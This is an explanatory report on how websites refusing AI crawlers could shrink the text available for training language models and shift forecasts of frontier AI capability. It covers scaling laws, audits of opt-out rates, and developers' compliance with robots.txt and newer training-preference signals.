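# How Rising Restrictions on Web Data Could Change Forecasts of Frontier AI Capability

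## How could a website's refusal to be crawled affect a forecast of AI capability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, called a token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. During pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next token, while the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often hundreds of billions of them) to make later predictions slightly better. The average error of the predictions is called the loss, and lower is better.

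Most of the text used to train AI models comes from the public web. Since 2023, many website owners have declared that AI developers may not use their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked this change across 14,000 web domains. Forecasts of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, rest largely on trends that formed while nearly all of the web was open. If the supply of text shrinks, those trends might change.

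### How web text reaches a model

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages, copies them and follows their links to other pages. Search engines depend on crawlers, and the large AI developers run their own. Many other developers start with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 to give researchers the kind of web archive that only search companies had at the time. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The latest, released in November 2026, has 2.2 billion pages and is free for anyone to download.

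Raw crawls are full of menus, duplicates and spam, so other groups filter them into cleaner collections. Google made one called C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019, and RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb also draw on Common Crawl. According to Common Crawl, its filtered pages supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found such pages in the training data of at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023. A website owner who blocks Common Crawl's crawler therefore keeps new pages out of many training sets at once. Copies already collected stay in the archive, because Common Crawl does not alter its raw files after writing them.

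The usual way to shut a crawler out is a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Three lines are enough:

```
# Keep OpenAI's training crawler off this site
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment, which crawlers skip. The second names the crawler, and the third puts the whole site off limits to it, since every address on the site begins with a slash. OpenAI says GPTBot collects content that may be used in training, and it treats a block on GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not be used for that purpose. The company's search crawler has a different name, so a site owner can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

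The rules in this example name only one crawler. A crawler that finds no rules under its own name follows the rules for "*", meaning all crawlers, and if the file has none of those either, it may fetch everything. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, could therefore still copy this site, and OpenAI could in principle get the text from Common Crawl. To prevent that, the owner has to add the two lines given on Common Crawl's *CCBot* page, which are the same as those above except for the crawler's name. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, presents the rules as requests to crawlers and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores them can still get the page unless the site has some other defence.

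### How much text a training run calls for

Whether missing pages matter depends partly on how much text developers need, and for that there is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve goes by the name of Chinchilla, after a model they trained to test it:

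L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the next word is rarely certain. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added because there is too little text, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Website opt-outs affect this last term.

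Enlarging a model and training it on more text both take computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text, and some split between the two gives the lowest loss. Earlier work recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Their finding led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which made the supply of text a far more pressing concern than it had seemed.

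If D = 20N, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which rearranges to D = √(20C/6). The research institute Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's model Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of it went into pretraining, the best split would be about 41 trillion tokens for a model of 2 trillion parameters.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters at the 20:1 ratio | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
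|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 289 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 408 trillion | 913 trillion |

The need for text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for ten times the tokens. For comparison, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024), estimate the stock of usable public text at a few hundred trillion tokens. The last column is included because developers often exceed 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of users. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the optimal ratio reasonable.

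The constants deserve some suspicion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, fitted the curve again and got different numbers. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which would raise the first row of the table from 41 to 76 trillion. The corrected ones bring the ratio back to about 20, in line with the original team's two other methods. With the corrected constants the law reads:

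L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the 41-trillion-token model, this gives a loss of about 1.864, of which 0.025 comes from the model's limited size and 0.022 from limited text. Removing half the text while keeping the model the same size raises the part from limited text by 29%, to 0.028, and the total loss to about 1.871.

Halving the text in the example raises loss only slightly, but small differences in loss can accompany large differences in capability. Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute as an older model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The corrected law predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.026 between the two, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, against Gopher's 60%. Halving the text in the example raises loss by about a quarter of that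 difference. The comparison is rough because it applies the law to about 80 times more text than the largest run used to fit the curve, and the same change in loss may not change exam scores by the same amount at every level.

Newer work supports the curve's general shape more than its use for long-range extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares rival formulas and finds that the Chinchilla form explains more than 99% of the variation when fitted to full sets of training runs. On one of those sets, a modified formula had less than half the Chinchilla form's error when both were extrapolated to larger amounts of text.

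Two of the law's simplifications matter more for opt-outs than its exact constants. Lovelace and colleagues stress that the law assumes every token is unique and read only once, so it does not cover a developer who trains on the same pages several times. It also counts all tokens equally, so a page of a medical reference work adds as much to D as a page of advertising copy of the same length, but the sites whose owners close them are hardly a random sample of the web.

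### Where text enters a forecast

A capability forecast states either what the best AI systems will be able to do by a certain date or when they will be able to do a certain thing. Most forecasts extend a past trend in one of several quantities, such as compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, each row of the table above follows the previous one after about 17 months. Epoch AI separately projected that, if current trends continue, there will be about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

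Compute is only an input, so other forecasters track test results. One measure they use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year.

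A third approach measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times how long human experts need for a set of mostly software tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled every 196 days (about seven months) from 2019 to 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes a forecast that started from a model that managed five-hour tasks, allowed for a little under two doublings in a year, and arrived at somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher thought forecasts of this kind were much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x year* instead extends the faster growth since 2024, which it takes to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, AI that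 can do most intellectual work as well as people. The choice of which period's growth to extend can easily change a forecast more than any plausible correction for missing web pages.

Other forecasters model AI research. They estimate how much AI systems speed up the work of making better AI systems, and then simulate the resulting feedback loop.

Trend forecasts rarely include text as a separate variable, but they depend on it implicitly. Over the years that produced these trends, developers increased their training data along with their compute, and Epoch AI lists data, compute and power as the factors that have consistently improved performance. Extending the trend means assuming that whatever drove it will continue, including the growth in text. A website's opt-out doesn't enter the calculation, so the forecaster has to judge whether to change the slope, and by how much.

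Villalobos and colleagues instead treat the stock of usable text as a limit. They project the size of the largest training sets and the stock of usable text, and estimate the year in which the two curves cross. For training set size, they average a continuation of past growth, about 2.4-fold a year, with a projection from compute that uses the square-root formula above. After the curves cross, more compute no longer comes with more unique text. Opt-outs reduce the usable stock, so the curves cross sooner. An earlier crossing does not necessarily mean slower AI progress. They thought it likely that developers would get past the shortage with synthetic data, which is text written by models, and with more efficient use of existing text.

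### From a refusal to a date

Between one owner's robots.txt file and a changed forecast lie six quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | The forecast stays put if |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of usable text | Tokens of public human writing good enough to train on | Training sets stay far below it |
| Restricted share | Fraction of those tokens from sites with an opt-out | Few tokens come from such sites |
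| Rate at which refusals are honoured | Fraction of opted-out tokens that developers really leave out | Developers train on them regardless |
| Loss of performance | How much worse a model does without the missing pages | The remaining pages teach the same things |
| Substitutes | How much of that loss repeated text, synthetic data or paid licences make good | They make good nearly all of it |
| Change of date | How much later the forecast capability arrives | Progress comes mainly from other sources |

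The first three combine in a formula. If S is the stock of text, r the restricted share and h the rate at which developers honour refusals, the text left for training is S × (1 − r × h). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of tokens come from sites with an opt-out and developers honour the opt-outs covering half of those tokens. Then 15% of the text drops out. If developers honour none, nothing drops out, whether owners have restricted 30% of the text or 90%. A forecaster can therefore infer little about AI progress from the restricted share alone.

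The later quantities work in the same way. Each is the fraction of the effect that carries through to the next step, so the final effect is large only if every value is high. It is zero if any value is zero, and very small if several are middling. Suppose a 15% cut in text slightly lowers a model's accuracy, and training a second time on the remaining pages restores most of the loss. That would not move the forecast date by an amount that any forecaster could detect.

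The stock is a partial exception. If there is far more text than anyone can use, opt-outs cannot cause a shortage, but they can still remove pages that have no equivalent elsewhere, such as a newspaper's archive or a specialist forum. This damage enters at the fourth row and does not depend on how many tokens remain.

The sixth row can also leave a forecast unchanged when all the others point to a loss. More text does not reliably lead to more capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, and that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The Epoch index has also risen faster since 2024, when developers changed how they train models after pretraining, a stage that relies much less on new web pages.

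## How much of the web refuses AI training?

Published figures for how much of the web refuses AI training range from below 1% to 60%, and most are sound. They differ because researchers study different parts of the web, and some count websites while others count tokens. A forecast needs the restricted share of tokens (r in the formula above), but few of the published figures are based on token counts.

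### The audit of 2024

The broadest token count comes from Longpre and colleagues, who studied 14,000 domains from the training sets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each set, which came to about 4,000 after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the 10 million domains that appear in all three sets. They used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, to check each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one crawler run by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive from the whole site.

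Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three sets in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the biggest suppliers, the restricted share rose much more sharply, within a year going from under 3% to 20–33%, depending on the set (28% for C4). News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise. Nearly 45% of the news tokens in this group were restricted by 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

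Restrictions on AI crawlers began to spread in August 2023, when OpenAI documented its crawler, GPTBot, and website owners could block it by name. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* found rules for GPTBot on almost 125,000 websites that month and on 578,000 by November.

Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted even if it blocked only one organisation, so the share restricted for any single developer was lower. Of the tokens from C4's biggest suppliers, 25.9% came from sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3% from sites that blocked Anthropic, and 9.8% from sites that blocked Google's AI training. Some of that gap probably reflects how well known each company is more than which ones site owners want to block, since owners have to list every crawler they want to keep out. Some owners also get the names wrong. Anthropic says that "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web" are not its own, but 4.5%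 of websites blocked at least one of those names without blocking its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

The share restricted by terms of service was far higher. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use, and the range across the three sets was 45–55%. These estimates are rough, and the one for RefinedWeb is 53%, give or take 30 points. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024, so most of the total probably comes from older, general bans on automated copying.

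### Did the trend continue?

Longpre and colleagues also projected their series a year ahead, using a standard statistical method to extrapolate from past values. They expected robots.txt to restrict another 2–4% of all tokens by April 2025, which implies a total of about 7–11%. Among tokens from the biggest suppliers, they expected it to restrict another 7–11%. They also expected terms-of-service restrictions to rise by 6–10 percentage points.

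Later data fit that range. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing every site that had opted out by January 2025 cut 8% of the tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English pages selected for educational quality. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, gives nearly the same loss for FineWeb-Edu, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. The project's leaders, Bosselut, Schlag and Jaggi, also co-wrote the Fan paper, so the two results amount to one check. That check is also fairly weak, because almost any continued growth in opt-outs would have produced a loss between 7% and 11%. The steeper projection for the biggest suppliers still needs a comparable recount.

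*Apertus* also filtered a collection in other languages, which shrank from 47 to 45 trillion tokens. This loss of about 4% was half the English figure, and most of it was in the larger European languages. So far, opt-outs seem to be more common on English-language sites.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report a higher number in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from every year since 2015 and checked whether the sites still let Common Crawl fetch those pages in August 2025. For text collected before 2024, over 20% of the tokens came from sites that no longer did. However, they sampled only from the million most visited websites, so their result need not conflict with the 8% that Fan and colleagues found. If the top million sites supplied 40% of FineWeb-Edu and all other sites blocked nothing, 20% of the top million's tokens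 would be 8% of the whole dataset, though the true proportions are unknown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked seven months later than Fan and colleagues and looked at individual pages, so their count includes sites that block only some sections.

### Counts of websites in 2026

The most recent large count covers ordinary websites. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). Of the 3.4 million sites that responded, only 1.3% had an opt-out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A site counted as having an opt-out if its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it used one of several newer signals, such as the line "Content-Signal: ai-train=no", which refuses AI training without having to name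 a crawler.

Popular sites refuse AI training far more often than other sites. In each country, sites on the Tranco list, a ranking of the most visited domains, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Among German sites in the global top 10,000, the rate was 31.3%, although that is only 41 of 131 sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in 2025, with 10.6% of the top million sites blocking GPTBot completely, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand.

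AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), which covers the global top 10,000 as of November 25, 2026, first gave the share of sites that block GPTBot as 25.2%, then corrected it to 16.8% four days later. AnswerIndex had counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler because their servers refused to provide the robots.txt file. The robots.txt standard treats such a refusal as a missing file, which leaves a crawler free to fetch anything. About 1,070 sites had a readable rule against GPTBot. Adding the 715 gave 1,785 out of 7,083 sites, or 25.2%, and removing them from both totals gives 1,070 out of 6,368, or 16.8%.

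The correction is right if the aim is to count stated refusals. It may understate how many sites are closed in practice, because a server that blocks the crawler from reading its robots.txt file may well block it from the site's pages too.

Much larger figures should be read with care. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular sites. Only 12.7% of them name an AI crawler in a rule against it, and that is the safer figure. The headline adds another 27.2% that, by Zyte's count, block all crawlers with a "*" rule. That count is hard to reconcile with AnswerIndex, which applies "*" rules to any crawler a site doesn't name and still found that only 6.7% of top sites block OpenAI's search crawler. If a quarter of popular sites really blocked every crawler, most of them would also disappear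 from Google.

Lawenda also searched terms of service and found terms refusing text mining or AI training on less than 0.1% of sites in every country, far below the 45% for C4. Lawenda's figure is a share of sites and the C4 figure is a share of tokens, but this explains only part of the gap, since Longpre and colleagues found restrictive terms on 15.7% of their randomly chosen domains. The rest is probably mostly because Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling, while Lawenda looked for explicit refusals of text mining or AI training. A forecaster who uses the 45% figure is assuming that a general ban on automated copying, perhaps written a decade ago, counts as a refusal of AI training.

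### The sources that close first

News publishers refuse AI training more often than almost any other kind of site, and reputable publishers refuse it more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a robots.txt file in May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

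Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reached a similar result using the same ratings but a different set of outlets. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies are limited by their reliance on one organisation's judgement of which outlets are reliable, and its coverage is mostly in English. But the gap is so wide that a moderate number of wrong ratings wouldn't close it.

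Other samples of publishers give rates both below and above these. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, tracks 504 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Of these, 38.1% block GPTBot, 41.3% block Common Crawl's crawler, and about half block no AI crawler. Zyte reports that 64% of newspapers have a rule that restricts an AI crawler by name.

The share of reputable news sites that block AI crawlers is growing more slowly than it did in late 2023. The share blocking at least one rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then took another 16 months to reach nearly 60%. The share blocking GPTBot was 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later, while the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%. So most of the later growth in blocking came from publishers that had already refused one AI company and were adding others. A forecaster who extended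 the late-2023 trend would have greatly overestimated how many more sites would start blocking.

Some publishers, including Reuters and Time, now block AI crawlers by default and admit only those on an approved list (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). This means they don't have to keep up with new crawler names, and they can easily admit a paying customer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti noticed that several publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly barred others, which they attributed to licensing deals. For publishers like these, a block is partly a way to open negotiations, and the text is still available for a fee.

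SimpleQA is a test of factual knowledge made up of short questions, many about obscure facts, each with web pages that support the answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version, dropped every question whose supporting pages belonged to publishers that use the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This removed 809 of the 2,664 questions left at that stage, or 30.4%. The test is not a random sample of the web, but the result suggests that pages with rare facts are several times more likely to be closed to AI training than the average page.

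Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a 2020 release of FineWeb, the larger English collection behind FineWeb-Edu, with one from 2025. Outlets with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. This fall is consistent with blocking but doesn't prove that blocking caused it. The average quality of the text did not drop, though they had expected it might. The share of FineWeb's tokens that scored high enough on an automatic quality rating to enter the educational subset rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Any text the best news sites have withdrawn is too small a share of the whole to lower the average.

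### Why 4%, 30% and 45% can all be true

An invented example shows how one set of websites can produce very different refusal rates. Suppose the web has 110 sites. Ten are popular and hold 10 million tokens each, and the other 100 are ordinary and hold 1 million each, for a total of 200 million tokens. Three popular sites and one ordinary site bar AI crawlers from everything. A fourth popular site bars them only from its archive, which holds 8 million of its 10 million tokens. Six of the popular sites and 20 of the ordinary ones have terms of service that forbid automated copying.

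| What a researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All sites with a full block | 4 of 110 | 3.6% |
| Popular sites with a full block | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Tokens on sites with a full block | 31 of 200 million | 15.5% |
| The same, plus the closed archive | 39 of 200 million | 19.5% |
| Tokens on sites whose terms forbid copying | 80 of 200 million | 40% |

The first two rows differ because popular sites refuse more often. The third is far above the first because popular sites also hold more text. The difference between full and partial blocks matters less on the real web than in this table, at least for news. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that when reputable news sites name an AI crawler, they bar it from the entire site in 98.4% of cases. Some sites do use partial blocks, such as the video platform Vimeo, which in 2025 closed its site to GPTBot except for its blog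 and product pages.

The published counts of sites line up in the same way:

| Sites | Date | Refusal counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed sites in five countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70–3.82% |
| Top million (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | August–September 2025 | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Top 10,000 (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | Block on GPTBot | 16.8% |
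| Misinformation sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | Full block on any AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Reputable news sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | Full block on any AI crawler | 60.0% |

None of these rates can be used as r. Converting a share of sites into a share of tokens requires knowing how much text each site holds, which most of these studies didn't measure.

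### Who sets the signal

Software companies often write the robots.txt files that opt websites out of AI training, so an opt-out may not reflect the site owner's decision. Many small sites run on hosted platforms that generate the file automatically. Lawenda compared the files with known vendors' templates to find out who had written each one.

The results depend almost entirely on the default setting. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its Polish shops carry the block. Shoptet, used mostly by Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops, also refuses AI training by default, and 60–67% of its shops in those countries carry the refusal. Squarespace and the network company Cloudflare offer a similar option but leave it off by default, and no more than 2.1% of their sites use it in any of the five countries. Among Squarespace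 sites the share is 0.19%. IdoSell's share is about 500 times as high, but its merchants are unlikely to care that much more about AI training than Squarespace site owners do. Most people in both groups have probably never opened the settings page.

Shoptet's default is also very new. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which points to a single software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, and the Slovak rate 0.88% instead of 2.94%.

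This makes extrapolation difficult. One company's product decision can multiply a country's refusal rate within weeks, and another can reverse it as quickly. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the earlier data. So far such jumps have involved small shops, whose product descriptions are unlikely to be what an AI developer would miss most. But by Longpre and colleagues' rough estimates, online shops supply about 20% of C4's tokens and blogs about 23%. If a large international host of shops or blogs made refusal the default, the restricted share could rise by several percentage points at once.

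### The refusals that Common Crawl can't see

Lawenda's rates for the five countries are probably too low because the list of sites came from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely get into the archive, and the list leaves out some of the sites that the study set out to count.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes the name of every registered domain, which made it possible to measure the error. Lawenda drew 10,000 of the 493,505 names at random. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of the opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, which made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it.

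The 2024 audit largely avoids this problem because its domains come from training sets whose newest pages date from June 2023, before the wave of refusals. Sites that blocked crawlers later are therefore still in the sample. An audit that started from a 2026 crawl would miss sites that had blocked Common Crawl for years. Those sites would be absent from both the numerator and the denominator, so the restricted share could seem to fall while refusals were rising. The best design, used by Fan and colleagues and by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, checks text collected before the refusals against current robots.txt files.

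### The figure for a forecast

For the formula S × (1 − r × h), a forecaster should use the share of all tokens that comes from sites with a robots.txt opt-out. The best measurements of this share are 5–7% for April 2024 and 8% for January 2025. There may be no 2026 token count as broad as the 2024 audit, so forecasters have to estimate the current share.

If the share kept growing by 2–4 points a year after January 2025, it would now be about 12–16%. Growth has levelled off among news publishers, which suggests a number at or below the bottom of that range, but over 20% of older educational text from popular sites was closed to Common Crawl by August 2025, which suggests a higher one. For English text, 12% is a reasonable central estimate, with 8% as a low case and 20% as a high one. The share across all languages is probably lower, perhaps by half.

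These values assume that a developer that honours an opt-out also deletes pages collected before it, as the *Apertus* team did. A developer that keeps its old copies loses only what the site publishes afterwards. In that case, r is close to zero for existing text and matters only for new text, where reputable news sites make up a larger share of what is missing.

The terms-of-service figure, 45% or more, belongs in a separate scenario in which courts or lawmakers require AI developers to obey general bans on copying. The overall share is the wrong figure to use for questions about particular kinds of knowledge, such as current events or obscure facts, because sites with that knowledge refuse AI training several times as often as other sites.

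## Do AI developers honour the refusals, and must they?

A refusal shrinks a developer's training set only if the developer obeys it and has no other copy of the text. In the best controlled test so far, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of a site that banned them outright. But both companies may hold older copies of pages that are now closed, and other organisations' crawlers may supply newer ones. Outside the European Union, the law does little to stop developers from using these copies. The fraction of opted-out tokens that developers leave out of training (h in the formula above) is therefore probably much lower than the behaviour of their crawlers suggests.

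### Ways to refuse, from weakest to strongest

The most common refusal is a robots.txt rule against a named crawler, and many owners name only a few. Among the sites with such rules in the five countries that Lawenda studied, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) named only one operator's crawlers. Between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and the rest left their text open to Common Crawl and, through it, to every AI company.

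Content Signals, the "ai-train=no" lines that Cloudflare introduced in 2025, address all developers at once, but a developer's software has to look for them. Google's robots.txt parser drops any line it doesn't recognise, and specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* warns site owners that Google and Microsoft have promised to read a different training signal. This limitation matters most where a platform has written the line for thousands of customers. Content Signals make up 81% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found in the Czech Republic and 75% of those in Slovakia, so most refusals in both countries take a form that those promises don't cover.

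In October 2026, four large developers backed a shared signal meant to fix both problems, but like the other two, it is only a request.

Blocking is stronger because the site's server, or the delivery network in front of it, recognises the crawler and refuses to send the page. Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, according to PPC Land, so a change in its defaults can close many sites to crawlers at once. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for domains that joined its network from September 15. In August it tied the default to a question at sign-up. New customers who say their site earns money from advertising start with training disallowed, and all other new customers start with no restrictions.

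Cloudflare also began to write customers' robots.txt files to match the settings in their accounts. The software refreshes the list of crawler names, so an owner who has refused training once will also refuse crawlers that appear later. Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training get special treatment. They keep their access to sites that refuse training only if their operators meet four conditions:

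- They respect a no-training preference in robots.txt.
- They let site owners opt out of AI summaries.
- They show owners which pages were available for training.
- They can demonstrate in public that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results.

No major operator yet offers the page-by-page report that the third condition demands.

Even a block works only if the crawler is recognised. In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser. A block also does not prevent developers from using a copy that somebody else has already made.

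### The shared signal of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would read one robots.txt instruction as a refusal of AI training. The same afternoon Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, told a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, that he had submitted the specification and that Anthropic had started to build support for it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from Kelley's draft:

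```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line here specifies a purpose instead of a crawler, and the lines below it work as before. This site refuses training on everything except its press kit.

Old refusals do not carry over to the new signal. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that a "*" rule never matches the new name, and that a file without the new group expresses no preference under the draft. No robots.txt file had that group on the day of the announcement, so owners who want to use the signal, or their platforms, have to add it.

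The signal also governs only how a page is used. A crawler that respects it may still fetch the page, but the developer is then supposed to leave the page out of training. Compliance is harder to check than with a ban on crawling, because the owner's server logs record visits but not what happened to the text afterwards.

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training; a separate setting covers use in AI answers |
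| Google | Early 2027, as an aim | Training of future Gemini models, and use of the site in Gemini's answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundational generative models |
| Anthropic | No date given | Training |

Google's row is broader because Google will treat the shared refusal as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control. That control covers both training and grounding, in which a model receives web pages while it writes an answer. If an owner refuses training, their pages will therefore also disappear from the sources of Gemini's answers, though not from Google Search. Some owners who would refuse training alone may allow both to keep their pages among Gemini's sources.

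Microsoft keeps the two uses apart, so a site can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. But Microsoft is retiring two older page-level tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that site owners have used to limit AI use, and the change could cancel some refusals by accident. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that sites with the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference from December 15, 2026. They must choose new settings by March 1, 2027, and the temporary preferences expire on September 30, 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on the whole site, so owners who convert only a few pages early could lose the refusals on the rest.

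In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls its support for the shared signal a "voluntary effort" and promises to keep respecting its existing crawler controls. It doesn't explain what will happen if a site allows GPTBot by name but refuses training through the signal, or whether a new refusal will apply to text OpenAI has already collected.

The IETF lists Kelley's specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, as an individual draft with "no formal standing" in the standards process, and it will expire in May 2027 unless Kelley renews it. The IETF's AI Preferences working group had already adopted two other drafts. Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) defines terms such as "AI training", though its August 2026 version opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The IETF's *AI Preference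 Attachment* (2025) adds a new kind of line, Content-Usage, to robots.txt. Kelley's draft borrows the vocabulary draft's definition of training but does not use the Content-Usage line, so existing crawlers could read it with little change.

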